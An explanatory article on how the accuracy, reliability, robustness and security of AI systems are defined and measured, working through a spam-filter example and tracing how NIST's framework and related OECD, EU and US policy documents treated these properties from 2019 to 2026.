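# Accuracy, Reliability, Robustness and Security of AI Systems and How They Are Measured

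## The four properties and what it means to measure them

Engineers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems by their accuracy, reliability, robustness and security. Roughly, accuracy is how often a system is right, reliability is how consistently it is right, robustness is how well it copes with change, and security is how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. The terms are older than AI, but they now appear together in government guidance, technical standards and European Union law.

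*Taxonomy of AI Risk*, an October 2021 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, classes accuracy, reliability, robustness and security as factors that designers and developers directly control and can measure by standard criteria. The draft, which fed into a later risk framework, classes safety, privacy and fairness separately because they depend on human judgment or context. If the claim about the first four is right, a regulator or customer can require the company that builds an AI system to meet a measurable standard. If it is only partly right, the scores also depend on circumstances outside the company's control, and a good score before release guarantees less than it seems to.

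### Four properties of a spam filter

An email spam filter is simple enough to illustrate all four properties. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the message is to be spam, and it moves high-scoring messages to a junk folder.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, by a stated metric on stated data. For the filter, that could be the share of a given batch of emails that end up in the right folder. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as required over repeated use under given conditions. For example, the filter should sort the same message correctly whether it is sent on Monday or again on Thursday. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, for instance when emails contain more typing errors or use a new page layout. Security is how well a system withstands people who try to make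 it fail, misbehave or leak information. Spammers disguise their wording to get past the filter, for example, and someone might also try to copy the model or extract private emails from it.

The boundaries between the four properties are less clear than the definitions suggest, and NIST has drawn them in different places. Two spam filters can have the same accuracy but different reliability if each gets 910 of 1,000 emails right on average, but one makes the same 90 mistakes on every run while the other makes different ones. Robustness and security often involve the same altered input. For example, "fr3e" is a robustness problem if a colleague types it by accident and a security problem if a spammer types it on purpose. The difference matters for measurement because the spammer can look at what got through and try again. Some documents pair security with resilience, the ability to keep working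 or recover after a fault or an attack.

### Data for building and data for testing

The developer of a modern spam filter trains it on emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, instead of writing rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores fit the labels. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to fit the parameters and validation data to tune the settings that training does not adjust. They use testing data to check the expected performance independently before the system goes on the market. "Holdout" is a looser word for data that the developer keeps out of training, and some teams keep one last holdout set that nobody uses until the end.

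The data is separated this way because a model can overfit, which means it matches accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. If every message from one travel agency in the training set happened to be spam, the filter may mark that agency's genuine invoices as spam too. An overfit model usually scores higher on its training data than on new data, for example 99% correct on the training emails and 91% on new ones. A model that does badly on both is underfit, which means it has missed the pattern.

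A test set also loses its value if the developer keeps going back to it. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course note, gives an example with 900 training items and 100 test items. An existing method scores 68% on the test items and a student's own method scores 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, then reaches 77% after eight experiments and reports that score. With only 100 test items, luck alone can move a score by several points, so the best score from many tries is partly due to luck.

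Reusing a test set may be less dangerous in practice than textbooks imply, at least under competition rules. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants build models for a prize. Entrants could check their progress against one holdout set as often as the rules allowed, and the organisers used a second set only once, to decide the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The risk is greater for a student with a deadline, only 100 test items and no rules limiting their reuse.

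A simpler failure is leakage, where information about the test data gets into training. If the same newsletter is in both the training and test sets, the filter can score well on it even if it does poorly on new mail.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the developer tests the filter on 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. The filter flags 150 emails, and 80 of them are spam. The remaining counts follow from these numbers, and engineers lay them all out in a table called a confusion matrix. "Positive" here means only that the filter flagged the email.

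| | Actually spam | Actually legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 830 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Google's *Accuracy, precision, recall*, part of the company's public machine-learning course, gives the usual formulas. Applied to these counts, they come out as follows:

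- Accuracy, the share of all emails that the filter handled correctly, is (80 + 830) / 1,000 = 91%.
- Precision, the share of flagged emails that are spam, is 80 / 150 = 53%.
- Recall, the share of the spam that the filter caught, is 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails that the filter junked, is 70 / 900 = 7.8%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.533 × 0.80 / (0.533 + 0.80) = 0.64.

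(The word "accuracy" does double duty. It names the broad property, and it names the first of these five metrics, which is only one way to measure that property.)

All five numbers describe the same filter on the same emails. A salesperson would quote the 91%, but an office worker who has found a client's contract in the junk folder would care more about the 53%, because it means nearly half the emails in that folder are legitimate.

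A filter that never flags anything would get all 900 legitimate emails right and all 100 spam messages wrong, for an accuracy of 90%, just one point below the working filter's 91%. This effect is stronger when the thing to detect is rarer. If 1% of emails were spam, a filter that flagged nothing would score 99%. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the 830 true negatives. But it gives precision and recall equal weight, which is probably wrong for email, since most people would rather delete a few spam messages than lose an important email.

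A low accuracy figure can also mislead. Google's *Check Your Understanding* describes a model that predicts which of 38 slots a roulette ball will land in and is right 4% of the time. Random guessing is right 2.6% of the time, so the model would be extremely valuable to a gambler.

The criteria have standard formulas, but people still have to choose among them. *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the formulas, along with controls on how testers should prepare data and limit leakage. A broader replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), became a registered draft in May 2026. The 2022 specification leaves the choice of formula to the use case and warns that accuracy alone can be inappropriate when the classes are unbalanced.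 NIST conceded in 2021 that people must decide which metrics to use and what values to demand. Two honest developers could therefore follow the same standard and report different headline numbers for the same filter.

### Thresholds

The counts above can't be computed until someone picks a threshold, the score above which the filter flags a message. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails, one with a score of 0.99 and one with a score of 0.51. With the same model, the filter flags both emails at a threshold of 0.5 but only the first at 0.95.

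Raising the threshold reduces the number of flagged emails, so false positives fall and missed spam rises. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the flagged emails in the example from 150 to 60, of which 50 are spam. Precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate drops to 1.1%, but recall falls to 50%. Accuracy rises to 94% even though the filter now misses half the spam. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to lose a legitimate email compared with receiving spam, which someone has to judge without a formula. A threshold of 0.5 is a poor default when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when spam is very rare.

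One common metric, AUC, is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a mail administrator can learn almost nothing from it about how many legitimate messages the filter will block next week, because that depends on the threshold in use.

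### When the data change

Even a clean test with a sensible metric covers only the emails in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends that developers pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Such test sets help as long as those conditions don't change.

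A spam filter's precision can fall sharply when only the mix of incoming mail changes. Suppose an email provider starts blocking most spam before it reaches the filter, so that spam falls from 10% of incoming mail to 1%. The filter still catches 80% of spam and still junks 7.8% of legitimate mail. Out of 1,000 emails, 10 are now spam and 990 are legitimate, and the filter flags 8 of the spam emails and 77 of the legitimate ones. Precision falls from 53% to 9%, but accuracy rises to 92%, so someone tracking only accuracy would think the filter had improved slightly.

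In that example only the mix changed, but the content can change too. If the company opens an office in Portugal and half its mail arrives in a language that was rare in the training set, recall and the false positive rate can themselves get worse.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, states in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that shifts in patient demographics, clinical practice, data inputs and health care infrastructure can degrade a device's performance. It also lists user behaviour and the way a device fits into daily work as factors. Developers evaluate many such devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA notes are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

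Continuing to measure a system after release would help, but it is difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST publication, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One barrier it reports is that the correct answers needed to check a system in use are often late, costly or missing. The spam filter has this problem in a mild form. Its users notice the spam that gets through, but they notice a wrongly junked email only if they look in the junk folder, and many never do. The publication also points out that many current AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so one test run may not accurately describe the system even on the day of the test.

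### What the developer chooses

The developer designs and builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. Under EU law, the provider is the party that places a system on the market. This is usually the developer, but it can be a company that has someone else build the system and sells it under its own name. The filter's developer might be a software firm, and its deployer might be a hospital that runs it on staff email.

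The software firm chooses which emails to collect, what kind of model to use, how to train it, what threshold to ship, and what safeguards to add, such as a list of trusted senders that the filter never blocks. It has no control over who writes to the hospital, what next year's mail looks like, or what spammers try. But the user of a model often tunes the threshold, so the hospital's administrator may have more say over the false positive rate than the firm.

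A careful developer can plan for much of this by gathering varied data, testing against likely attacks and retraining when the mail changes, and these steps make a large difference to how well the filter keeps working. But they give the developer influence over future results, which is weaker than the direct control NIST claims. The difference is probably greatest for security, because attackers adapt to whatever the developer does and tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

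For any published figure about an AI system, then, three questions are worth asking. With the filter's 91%, the answers run like this:

1. What did the developer choose? The training emails, the model, the training procedure, the safeguards and the threshold at which the filter flagged 150 messages.
2. What was measured? The share of correct decisions on one set of 1,000 emails, a tenth of them spam, in a single run. Nobody repeated the run, altered the messages or attacked the filter, so the figure concerns accuracy and leaves the other three properties untested.
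3. What could change the result without the developer doing anything? The proportion of spam could fall, the hospital could move the threshold or start getting mail in another language, and spammers could reword their messages.

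## How NIST defined technical characteristics and then dropped the category

In October 2021, NIST began classing accuracy, reliability, robustness and security as properties that designers directly control. The first draft of its risk framework kept this category in March 2022, but the second draft dropped it that August. NIST also changed the definitions of some of the four terms between versions, so an unchanged spam filter could count as more reliable under a later version than under an earlier one.

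### Three classes of characteristics

In 2021 NIST was preparing a voluntary framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI. It asked the public for advice and proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, reliability, robustness and security. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, replied with *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (2021). It warned of a large gap between a system that works under ideal conditions and one that works in the real world, and it wanted the framework to cover more than technical matters. It also said there are many ways to measure performance besides accuracy.

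A month later, NIST published its taxonomy paper, which builds on the replies and sorts the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three classes:

- **Technical design attributes** are accuracy, reliability, robustness, and "resilience or security". Testers can measure them with criteria that people have traditionally applied to machine learning, or that a program might apply automatically in the future.
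- **Socio-technical attributes** are explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. They depend on how people perceive a system. Any assessment that a human makes, or that needs human interpretation, belongs here.
- **Guiding principles** are fairness, accountability and transparency. They express what a society values, and nobody can measure them consistently across domains because they depend on context.

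For a spam filter, the first class would include the share of spam it catches, the second whether office workers can understand why it junked a message, and the third whether it treats small suppliers fairly. NIST wanted the three classes to simplify several overlapping lists of principles from governments and international bodies, and did not claim that the classes covered everything.

### The argument for automatic measurement

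NIST gave a reason for putting the four technical properties together, which runs in four steps:

1. An automatable process can measure how large each technical risk is, without extensive human input.
2. It is therefore possible, at least in principle, to develop domain-agnostic measures, which work the same way whatever the system is for.
3. System designers can write these measures into requirements documents, with specific thresholds.
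4. Organisations can then manage the risks with ordinary systems engineering, as they do for other machines.

If this works, a hospital could write into its contract that a spam filter must catch at least 80% of spam and mark at most 1% of legitimate mail as spam, and a program could check both numbers overnight. The formula for recall is the same for a spam filter and a tumour detector, so the hospital's buyers would need to learn it only once.

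But the acceptable value depends on the task. Catching 80% of spam is decent, while a scanner that catches only 80% of tumours might be unacceptable. This is why NIST left the choice of metrics and values to human judgment. It put that passage under the socio-technical attributes, even though the passage is about which technical measures suit a given task. The program in the hospital example automates the arithmetic, but people must first choose the metric and the threshold, collect the emails, and decide which ones count as spam.

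The argument is weakest for security, which NIST classed as technical although it had no agreed measure. NIST wrote that researchers were still developing specific measures for security and that reducing the risk was an open area of research. NIST also wrote in its entry on safety that determinations of security "as a value" resemble determinations of safety, which experts make relative to society's expectations and regulators revise over time, so security also belonged partly in the socio-technical class.

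Robustness raises a different problem because developers can't fully control where their models are used. NIST advised recognising the limits of the data and making sure that nobody uses a model "off label", in settings that its training data do not represent. A software firm can choose varied training emails for an email filter and warn customers that they all came from law firms, but it can't easily stop a hospital from installing the filter.

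### Borrowed ideas of validity

NIST explained three of the four properties by analogy with the social sciences, where a measurement is valid if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Social scientists commonly distinguish four kinds of validity.

NIST defined accuracy as whether a model correctly captures a relationship that exists in its training data. In NIST's scheme, this resembles statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the data support a claim that two things are related. If the word "invoice" appears in more spam than legitimate mail in a small batch, for example, the link might be real or due to chance. NIST recommended the usual error rates and checks for underfitting and overfitting.

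Reliability resembles construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the intended concept. If a developer labels as spam every email that users deleted unread, the filter may learn to detect boring emails, such as fire drill reminders. Construct validity includes convergent validity, which means that a score agrees with other signs of the same concept, and discriminant validity, which means that it doesn't track a different one. A good spam score should rise with the number of users who report a message, but not just because the sender writes clumsy English.

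Robustness resembles external validity, which is whether a finding holds for other people, places and times. NIST suggested measuring robustness by the errors a model makes on new datasets. It also suggested a "gradient of similarity" to account for how closely a new setting resembles the ones already tested.

Internal validity, the remaining kind, concerns cause and effect. NIST covered it under accuracy rather than giving it a property of its own, and noted that current machine learning methods can't guarantee that a model has found a causal relationship. For example, a filter might learn that messages sent at 3 a.m. are spam because one gang of spammers worked at that hour. When the gang changes its schedule, the pattern no longer helps identify spam. Security had no counterpart among the four kinds of validity, probably because social scientists rarely study people who are trying to sabotage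 the research.

For reliability NIST also suggested a specific statistic, Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The "raters" can be repeated runs of one system. Suppose a filter flags 15% of emails overall, and two runs agree on 95% of emails on average. Two runs would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of emails by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that makes the same 90 mistakes on every run would score 1, because kappa measures only consistency.

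The analogies help to explain what can go wrong with each property, but they fit badly with the claim about automatic measurement. Social scientists have to use evidence and theory to argue that a conclusion is valid. External validity is especially hard to automate because it concerns people and places that nobody has sampled. Errors on new datasets are good evidence about robustness, but only for settings where somebody has collected data.

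### What changed by March 2022

NIST released the first full draft of the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on March 17, 2022. The draft kept the three classes and renamed the first one "technical characteristics". It defined this class almost as before, as properties that designers and developers control directly and that can be measured by standard criteria, but it changed the definitions of the individual properties.

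| Property | October 2021 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model correctly captures a relationship in its training data. Like statistical conclusion validity. | Same definition and analogy, plus a statement that the acceptable threshold depends heavily on context. |
| Reliability | Small changes in the input barely affect the output, and there is no measurement bias. Like construct validity. | The model consistently gives the same results, within acceptable statistical error. Like "construct reliability". |
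| Robustness | The model works in settings beyond those it was trained for. Like external validity. | Factors that nobody controls barely affect the model. Tests can use small input changes or new datasets. No analogy. |
| Resilience or security | The model withstands attacks and unexpected changes. Researchers are still developing measures. | Nearly the same, plus the theft of models and training data. No comment on the state of the measures. |

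In October, NIST defined reliability by sensitivity to small input changes, but by March it used that sensitivity to test robustness. Suppose a tester changes one character in each of 1,000 emails, and a spam filter's decision stays the same for 960 of them. The 96% is a reliability score under the October definition and a robustness score under the March one. If the tester then runs the original emails twice and gets identical decisions both times, the filter is 100% reliable under the March definition. If a spammer had made the character changes, the test would have counted as a security test under both versions.

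The March definition of reliability is closer to ordinary usage than the October one, and it suits Fleiss' kappa better. But a buyer who reads that a product is "reliable according to NIST" would need to know which document the supplier meant.

The new definition of robustness also fits awkwardly in its class. NIST described a robust model as one with minimum sensitivity to "uncontrollable factors", but put robustness in a class of properties that designers directly control. This can sensibly be read to mean that a developer controls how sensitive an email filter is to changes in what people write, but not the changes themselves. Someone still has to anticipate how email might change and decide which changes to test for. If the actual changes are larger than those tested, the filter's performance will drop even though the developer did the job properly.

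NIST also became more cautious about automation. In October it said that an automatable process could directly measure the technical risks and that domain-agnostic measures were possible in principle. In March, in its section on technical characteristics, it said only that automating explicit measures and setting thresholds in requirements "may be possible", and it no longer mentioned domain-agnostic measures. It added that organisations often check the validity of deployed systems with continuing audits or monitoring, which a test before release can't replace.

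NIST also changed the passage on human judgment, which in October had answered a question about how to choose technical measures. In March NIST replaced the question with a statement that socio-technical characteristics, "unlike technical characteristics", require significant human input and can't yet be measured automatically. This made it seem that people need to choose metrics and thresholds only for properties such as privacy and safety. But one page earlier, NIST had written that the right threshold for accuracy depends heavily on context.

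### What commenters thought of the split

NIST invited comments on the draft until April 29. Its *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, H&A Luxury Group and Germany's federal office for information security.

The split had practical appeal because a company could use it to decide which questions to give its test engineers and which needed wider discussion. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, expected a common taxonomy to make AI risks easier to discuss and considered the three-part version comprehensive.

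The Responsible AI Institute (2022) was more divided. It was developing a certification programme for AI systems, so it had practical experience of sorting these properties. Its reviewer found it useful to separate risks in a system's operation from those that involve more human calibration. But after testing the distinction with several use cases, the reviewer wasn't sure what value it added, since people's design choices also influence the technical properties. The reviewer also rejected the idea that statistical tests suit only technical properties while socio-technical ones need reviews of a company's processes. The reviewer's main worry was that separate categories would hide how much the properties depend on each other.

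The institute went further in its covering letter, reporting that sorting characteristics into the three classes is "not as straightforward in practice as it may appear" and questioning whether the sorting mattered as much as describing the risks. It gave the example of safety, which is a good guiding principle but also something engineers can test by checking whether a system follows safety standards. The institute's own scheme put model accuracy under "system operations", alongside data quality and human involvement, and put reliability in a group called "robustness, security, and safety". NIST had placed safety in a different class from reliability, robustness and security. The letter contains no data on how often people disagreed about the sorting, but it comes from people who had tried to do it.

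The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected for other reasons. It told NIST in *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) that the technical characteristics "generally are policy considerations". It worried that NIST might make policy judgments while AI laws were still developing, and it wanted companies to be able to use whatever standards emerged. The Chamber had an interest in a loose framework, and it gave little argument for treating something like an error rate as a matter of policy.

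The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had a better-founded complaint about the word "accuracy". In comments on the framework's measurement section, it called the word misleading and said it could perpetuate problematic algorithms. It proposed replacing the word with a metric approved for the particular algorithm, and argued that developers should be able to defend the metric they choose. For the list of technical characteristics, it preferred "predictive accuracy". A spam filter that flags nothing is 90% accurate if 90% of emails are legitimate, even though it catches no spam. Choosing a metric that has to be defended also takes human judgment, which makes the category look less technical than NIST had suggested.

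The most direct criticism came from six researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) called the split "problematic". They argued that all three classes are socio-technical, because people need some judgment to choose the metrics and thresholds for every property. They supported this by quoting the sentence that NIST had just attached to the socio-technical class, and asked NIST at least to add a note applying that sentence to all three classes. They also suggested that the categories might not be helpful, and found it unclear how "resilience or ML security" differed from robustness.

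Every property may need some judgment, but some need more than others. Once two laboratories agree on a set of labelled emails and a threshold, they should calculate the same recall for the same filter. But they may not even agree on what to count to judge whether the filter is fair. NIST could have kept the classes as a rough scale of how much judgment each property needs. That would have been less useful to the hospital's contract writers, though, because they couldn't tell from a scale which properties they could leave to a program.

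### The August 2022 draft

The three classes are gone from the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated August 18. In their place is a single list of seven characteristics, on which trustworthy AI is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- fair, with bias managed
- secure and resilient
- transparent and accountable
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced

NIST removed the phrase about direct control along with the technical class. It now described AI systems as socio-technical, meaning that human, organisational and technical factors all shape them. It moved the sentence on human judgment to the introduction of the whole list, so people must use judgment to choose the metrics and thresholds for accuracy and security as well as for privacy. NIST partly kept the old division by writing that many of the characteristics are directly connected to human behaviour and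 the workings of society. Its examples were bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy, none of which had been in the technical class.

UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) commended NIST for removing the "confusing split" and for confirming that all the characteristics involve human judgment. The August text is close to the note that Barrett and colleagues had proposed in April, so their letter probably had some influence. But NIST said only that the draft incorporated the feedback it had received. There were about 90 submissions, so others may well have asked for the same change.

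NIST also changed its treatment of security and resilience. In comments on the March draft, the consulting firm Avanade had asked NIST to clearly distinguish security, the ability to prevent misuse and attack, from resilience, the ability to keep operating through a failure or an attack. In August NIST called the two "related but distinct". It defined resilience as the ability to return to normal after an attack, and said security also includes avoiding attacks and protecting against them.

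Between March and August, NIST changed its account of who makes the decisions behind the calculation of an error rate, but the calculation itself stayed the same. A company that had relied on the March draft could have kept all its tests and would only have had to explain why it chose them.

### Where the four properties ended up

NIST published the final framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, in January 2023. It keeps a list of seven characteristics but no longer groups accuracy, reliability, robustness and security together. It places the first three under "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows in a diagram as the base for the other characteristics. Security has a separate heading with resilience.

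Most of the definitions come from international standards, mainly a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary that NIST had already started to use in August. In plain words, they are:

- **Validation** confirms with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.
- **Accuracy** is how close results are to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions".
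- **Robustness**, which NIST also calls generalizability, is the ability to keep up a level of performance in a variety of circumstances.
- **Resilience** is the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes, and to degrade safely when that is necessary.
- **Security** is the ability to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. For a spam filter, this means that outsiders can't read the emails, tamper with the model or put it out of action.

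These definitions are broad enough to apply to a water pump, so a tester can't use them until someone specifies the details. For reliability, the software firm and the hospital would have to agree what counts as a failure, how long the filter must go without one, and under which conditions. They might agree on no more than five lost patient referrals a year, with mail in English and at most 20,000 messages a day. If the hospital later exceeds that volume or starts to receive messages in Portuguese, the agreed figure no longer applies.

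Measuring accuracy also involves judgment, because somebody has to decide which values to accept as "true". If a nurse signed up for a newsletter six years ago and has forgotten about it, one person labelling the emails may call it spam and another may not, so the filter's measured accuracy will depend slightly on who labelled them.

NIST made some smaller changes between August and January. It changed "must" to "should" in the sentence telling people to use human judgment. In August it had called accuracy and robustness interdependent, but in January it said they can be in tension. For example, training a spam filter on large amounts of misspelled spam may help it catch more disguised messages but also make it junk more legitimate emails that contain typos.

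External validity also moved. In 2021 it was the analogy for robustness, but in the final framework NIST says that accuracy measures should demonstrate it by showing that results generalise beyond the training conditions. By this standard, a 91% score on one batch of emails would be incomplete even as an accuracy figure until the developer had tested the filter on mail from other sources. NIST also suggests breaking results down by data segment.

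Responsibility for the results is also shared more widely than in 2021. NIST notes that developers and deployers may see the characteristics differently, and it makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI suits a given purpose. The framework allows for properties that testers can't measure. NIST's *Measure*, the metrics part of its online playbook, tells organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any risks or characteristics they will not or cannot measure.

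### From common measures to customised assessments

NIST is revising the framework, partly on instructions from the White House. The revision was still in progress in August 2026, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), and the playbook is due for an update only after the revision is finished. The 2023 definitions are still the published ones.

NIST has published several drafts on how to test AI systems. The one closest to the 2021 idea of automatic measurement is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which covers benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that a program can run and score. It asks for comments on preliminary practices for language models and AI agents, and acknowledges that consistent practices to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". The automation NIST hoped for now exists in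 some areas, but there are no settled rules for interpreting the scores.

Both the terms and the measures for AI security are still unsettled. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on, and defences for, "agentic SI systems", which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal agencies have had to use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" since an executive order in September. NIST is taking comments on the draft until December 18, and wants the taxonomy to give people a common language for later standards on assessing security. Five years earlier, it had classed security among the properties that testers can measure by standard criteria.

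NIST has also become wary of prescribing specific tests. Its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* outlines a draft standard on AI testing. NIST said it did not expect the draft to recommend specific methods, because AI and the methods for testing it are changing too quickly. The standard would instead help practitioners design tests for their own systems and cases. The draft would become an international project only if a US standards committee proposed it to the ISO/IEC committee on AI and that committee took it up.

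The clearest contrast with 2021 is NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method that an organisation can use to build an assessment around its own objectives. The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST says the method is flexible because AI has many uses, and requirements and evaluation methods can differ significantly between fields. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. NIST accepted comments on the draft until October 6.

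This is very different from a domain-agnostic measure that a program applies to any system, although some of the 2021 idea remains. NIST intends the method to work for simple statistical models, language models and agents, even if the individual tests don't apply to all of them. An organisation can also include standard metrics such as recall, which has the same formula in every assessment.

Results from customised tests are harder to compare than results from a common test. A hospital buying a spam filter might test it on a month of its own mail and count the lost referrals, while a bank might hire people to write convincing fake invoices and count how many get through. Each would learn more about its own risks than it would from a general score of 91%. But if the hospital tested one supplier's filter and the bank tested another's, nobody could tell from the results which filter was better.

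## Why the same properties recur in policy documents

For its 2021 taxonomy, NIST compared its list of characteristics with three existing policy documents. An expert group working for the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles a month later. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on federal agencies' own use of AI, in December 2020.

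A table at the end of NIST's paper compares the lists, and similar words appear in every column. The groups that wrote the lists did not work independently, so this overlap is weaker evidence that accuracy, reliability, robustness and security belong together than it would otherwise be. Only the EU guidelines contain all four words, and the same word means different things in different documents.

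### What the three documents contain

In the technical attributes row of its table, NIST lists "robustness" and "security" for the OECD and "technical robustness" for the EU. For the US order, it lists "purposeful and performance-driven", "accurate, reliable, and effective" and "secure and resilient". Going by the table, only the US order covers accuracy and reliability, and the EU guidelines do not cover security.

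Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is titled "Robustness, security and safety". Under this principle, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. The OECD didn't define robust, secure and safe separately. It also didn't mention accuracy or reliability, so a spam filter that misses half the spam could arguably meet the principle if it harms nobody.

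The EU entry in NIST's paper is misleading because it includes only half of the original heading and omits the properties listed under it. The full heading, "Technical robustness and safety", is one of seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). PANELFIT, a European project on data ethics and law, lists its four sub-components as resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines therefore grouped all four properties under one heading two and a half years before NIST's paper.

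An earlier version, the *Draft ethics guidelines* (2018) by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), described accuracy as the ability to classify things correctly or make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. It paired reliability with reproducibility, meaning that an independent evaluator can confirm the results. Security appeared as "resilience to attack", which covered hacking and tampering with data. All of these came under the heading of robustness, which also meant coping with errors at any stage from design to use.

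Under the draft's definition, the hospital's spam filter would be reliable if an outside laboratory could repeat the developer's test and also get 91%. The experts changed this definition in the final guidelines, where a reliable system is one that works properly "with a range of inputs and in a range of situations". That is close to what NIST called robustness in 2021.

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) has nine principles. GovCDOIQ's *EO 13960* summarises them as requiring federal AI use to be accurate, reliable, effective, safe, secure and resilient, among other things. Robustness is not on the list. The order applies to agencies as users of AI, and it ties accuracy and reliability to using an AI system only for the kinds of case its developer trained it for. NIST therefore matched a duty on the deployer with a class of properties that it said designers control.

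"Purposeful and performance-driven" is an even odder match. It means using AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, which is a judgment that no standard metric can settle.

| Document | Heading | Which of the four it names | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Robustness, security and safety | Robustness, security | The system functions appropriately, even under misuse or adverse conditions. No separate definitions. |
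| EU guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | All four | Accuracy is making correct decisions, reliability is working across inputs and situations, and security is resilience to attack. Robustness is the umbrella term. |
| US order, 2020 | "Accurate, reliable, and effective" and "Safe, secure, and resilient" | Accuracy, reliability, security | The agency keeps to uses that match the system's training and protects the system from manipulation. |

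All three documents put safety under the same heading as security or robustness. NIST split each of those headings, placing the technical half with its technical attributes and safety in the socio-technical class. The boundary that matters most for the claim about designers' control is therefore NIST's own, although the table's layout makes it look as if it also appears in the other documents.

NIST published a new version of the table in August 2022, with a column headed "EU AI Act (Proposed)". Its entries include technical robustness, human agency and oversight, data governance, and diversity and fairness. These are the headings of the seven requirements in the ethics guidelines, sometimes split up, with only societal and environmental well-being missing. The Commission's proposal for the Act had an article titled "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but neither "accuracy" nor "cybersecurity"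 appears in the column. NIST most likely changed the column's label and kept the guidelines' wording. Anyone relying on the table would have concluded that the proposed law did not cover accuracy.

### Later documents

None of the three original documents has lapsed, but only the US order is binding, and only on federal agencies. The order appears to still be in force, since the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cited it in 2025 guidance. The EU guidelines were always voluntary. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments without legal force.

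The OECD revised its principles in 2023 and 2024. It moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to the principle on accountability. It also added to principle 1.4 that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, along with a provision on "information integrity", which concerns misinformation. The heading of principle 1.4 still begins with robustness and security, and its text still doesn't mention accuracy or reliability.

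In its April 2025 guidance, OMB tells US federal agencies to prioritise "safe, secure, and resilient" systems in their own use of AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers agencies' purchases of large language models. Sellers have to supply documents that include benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

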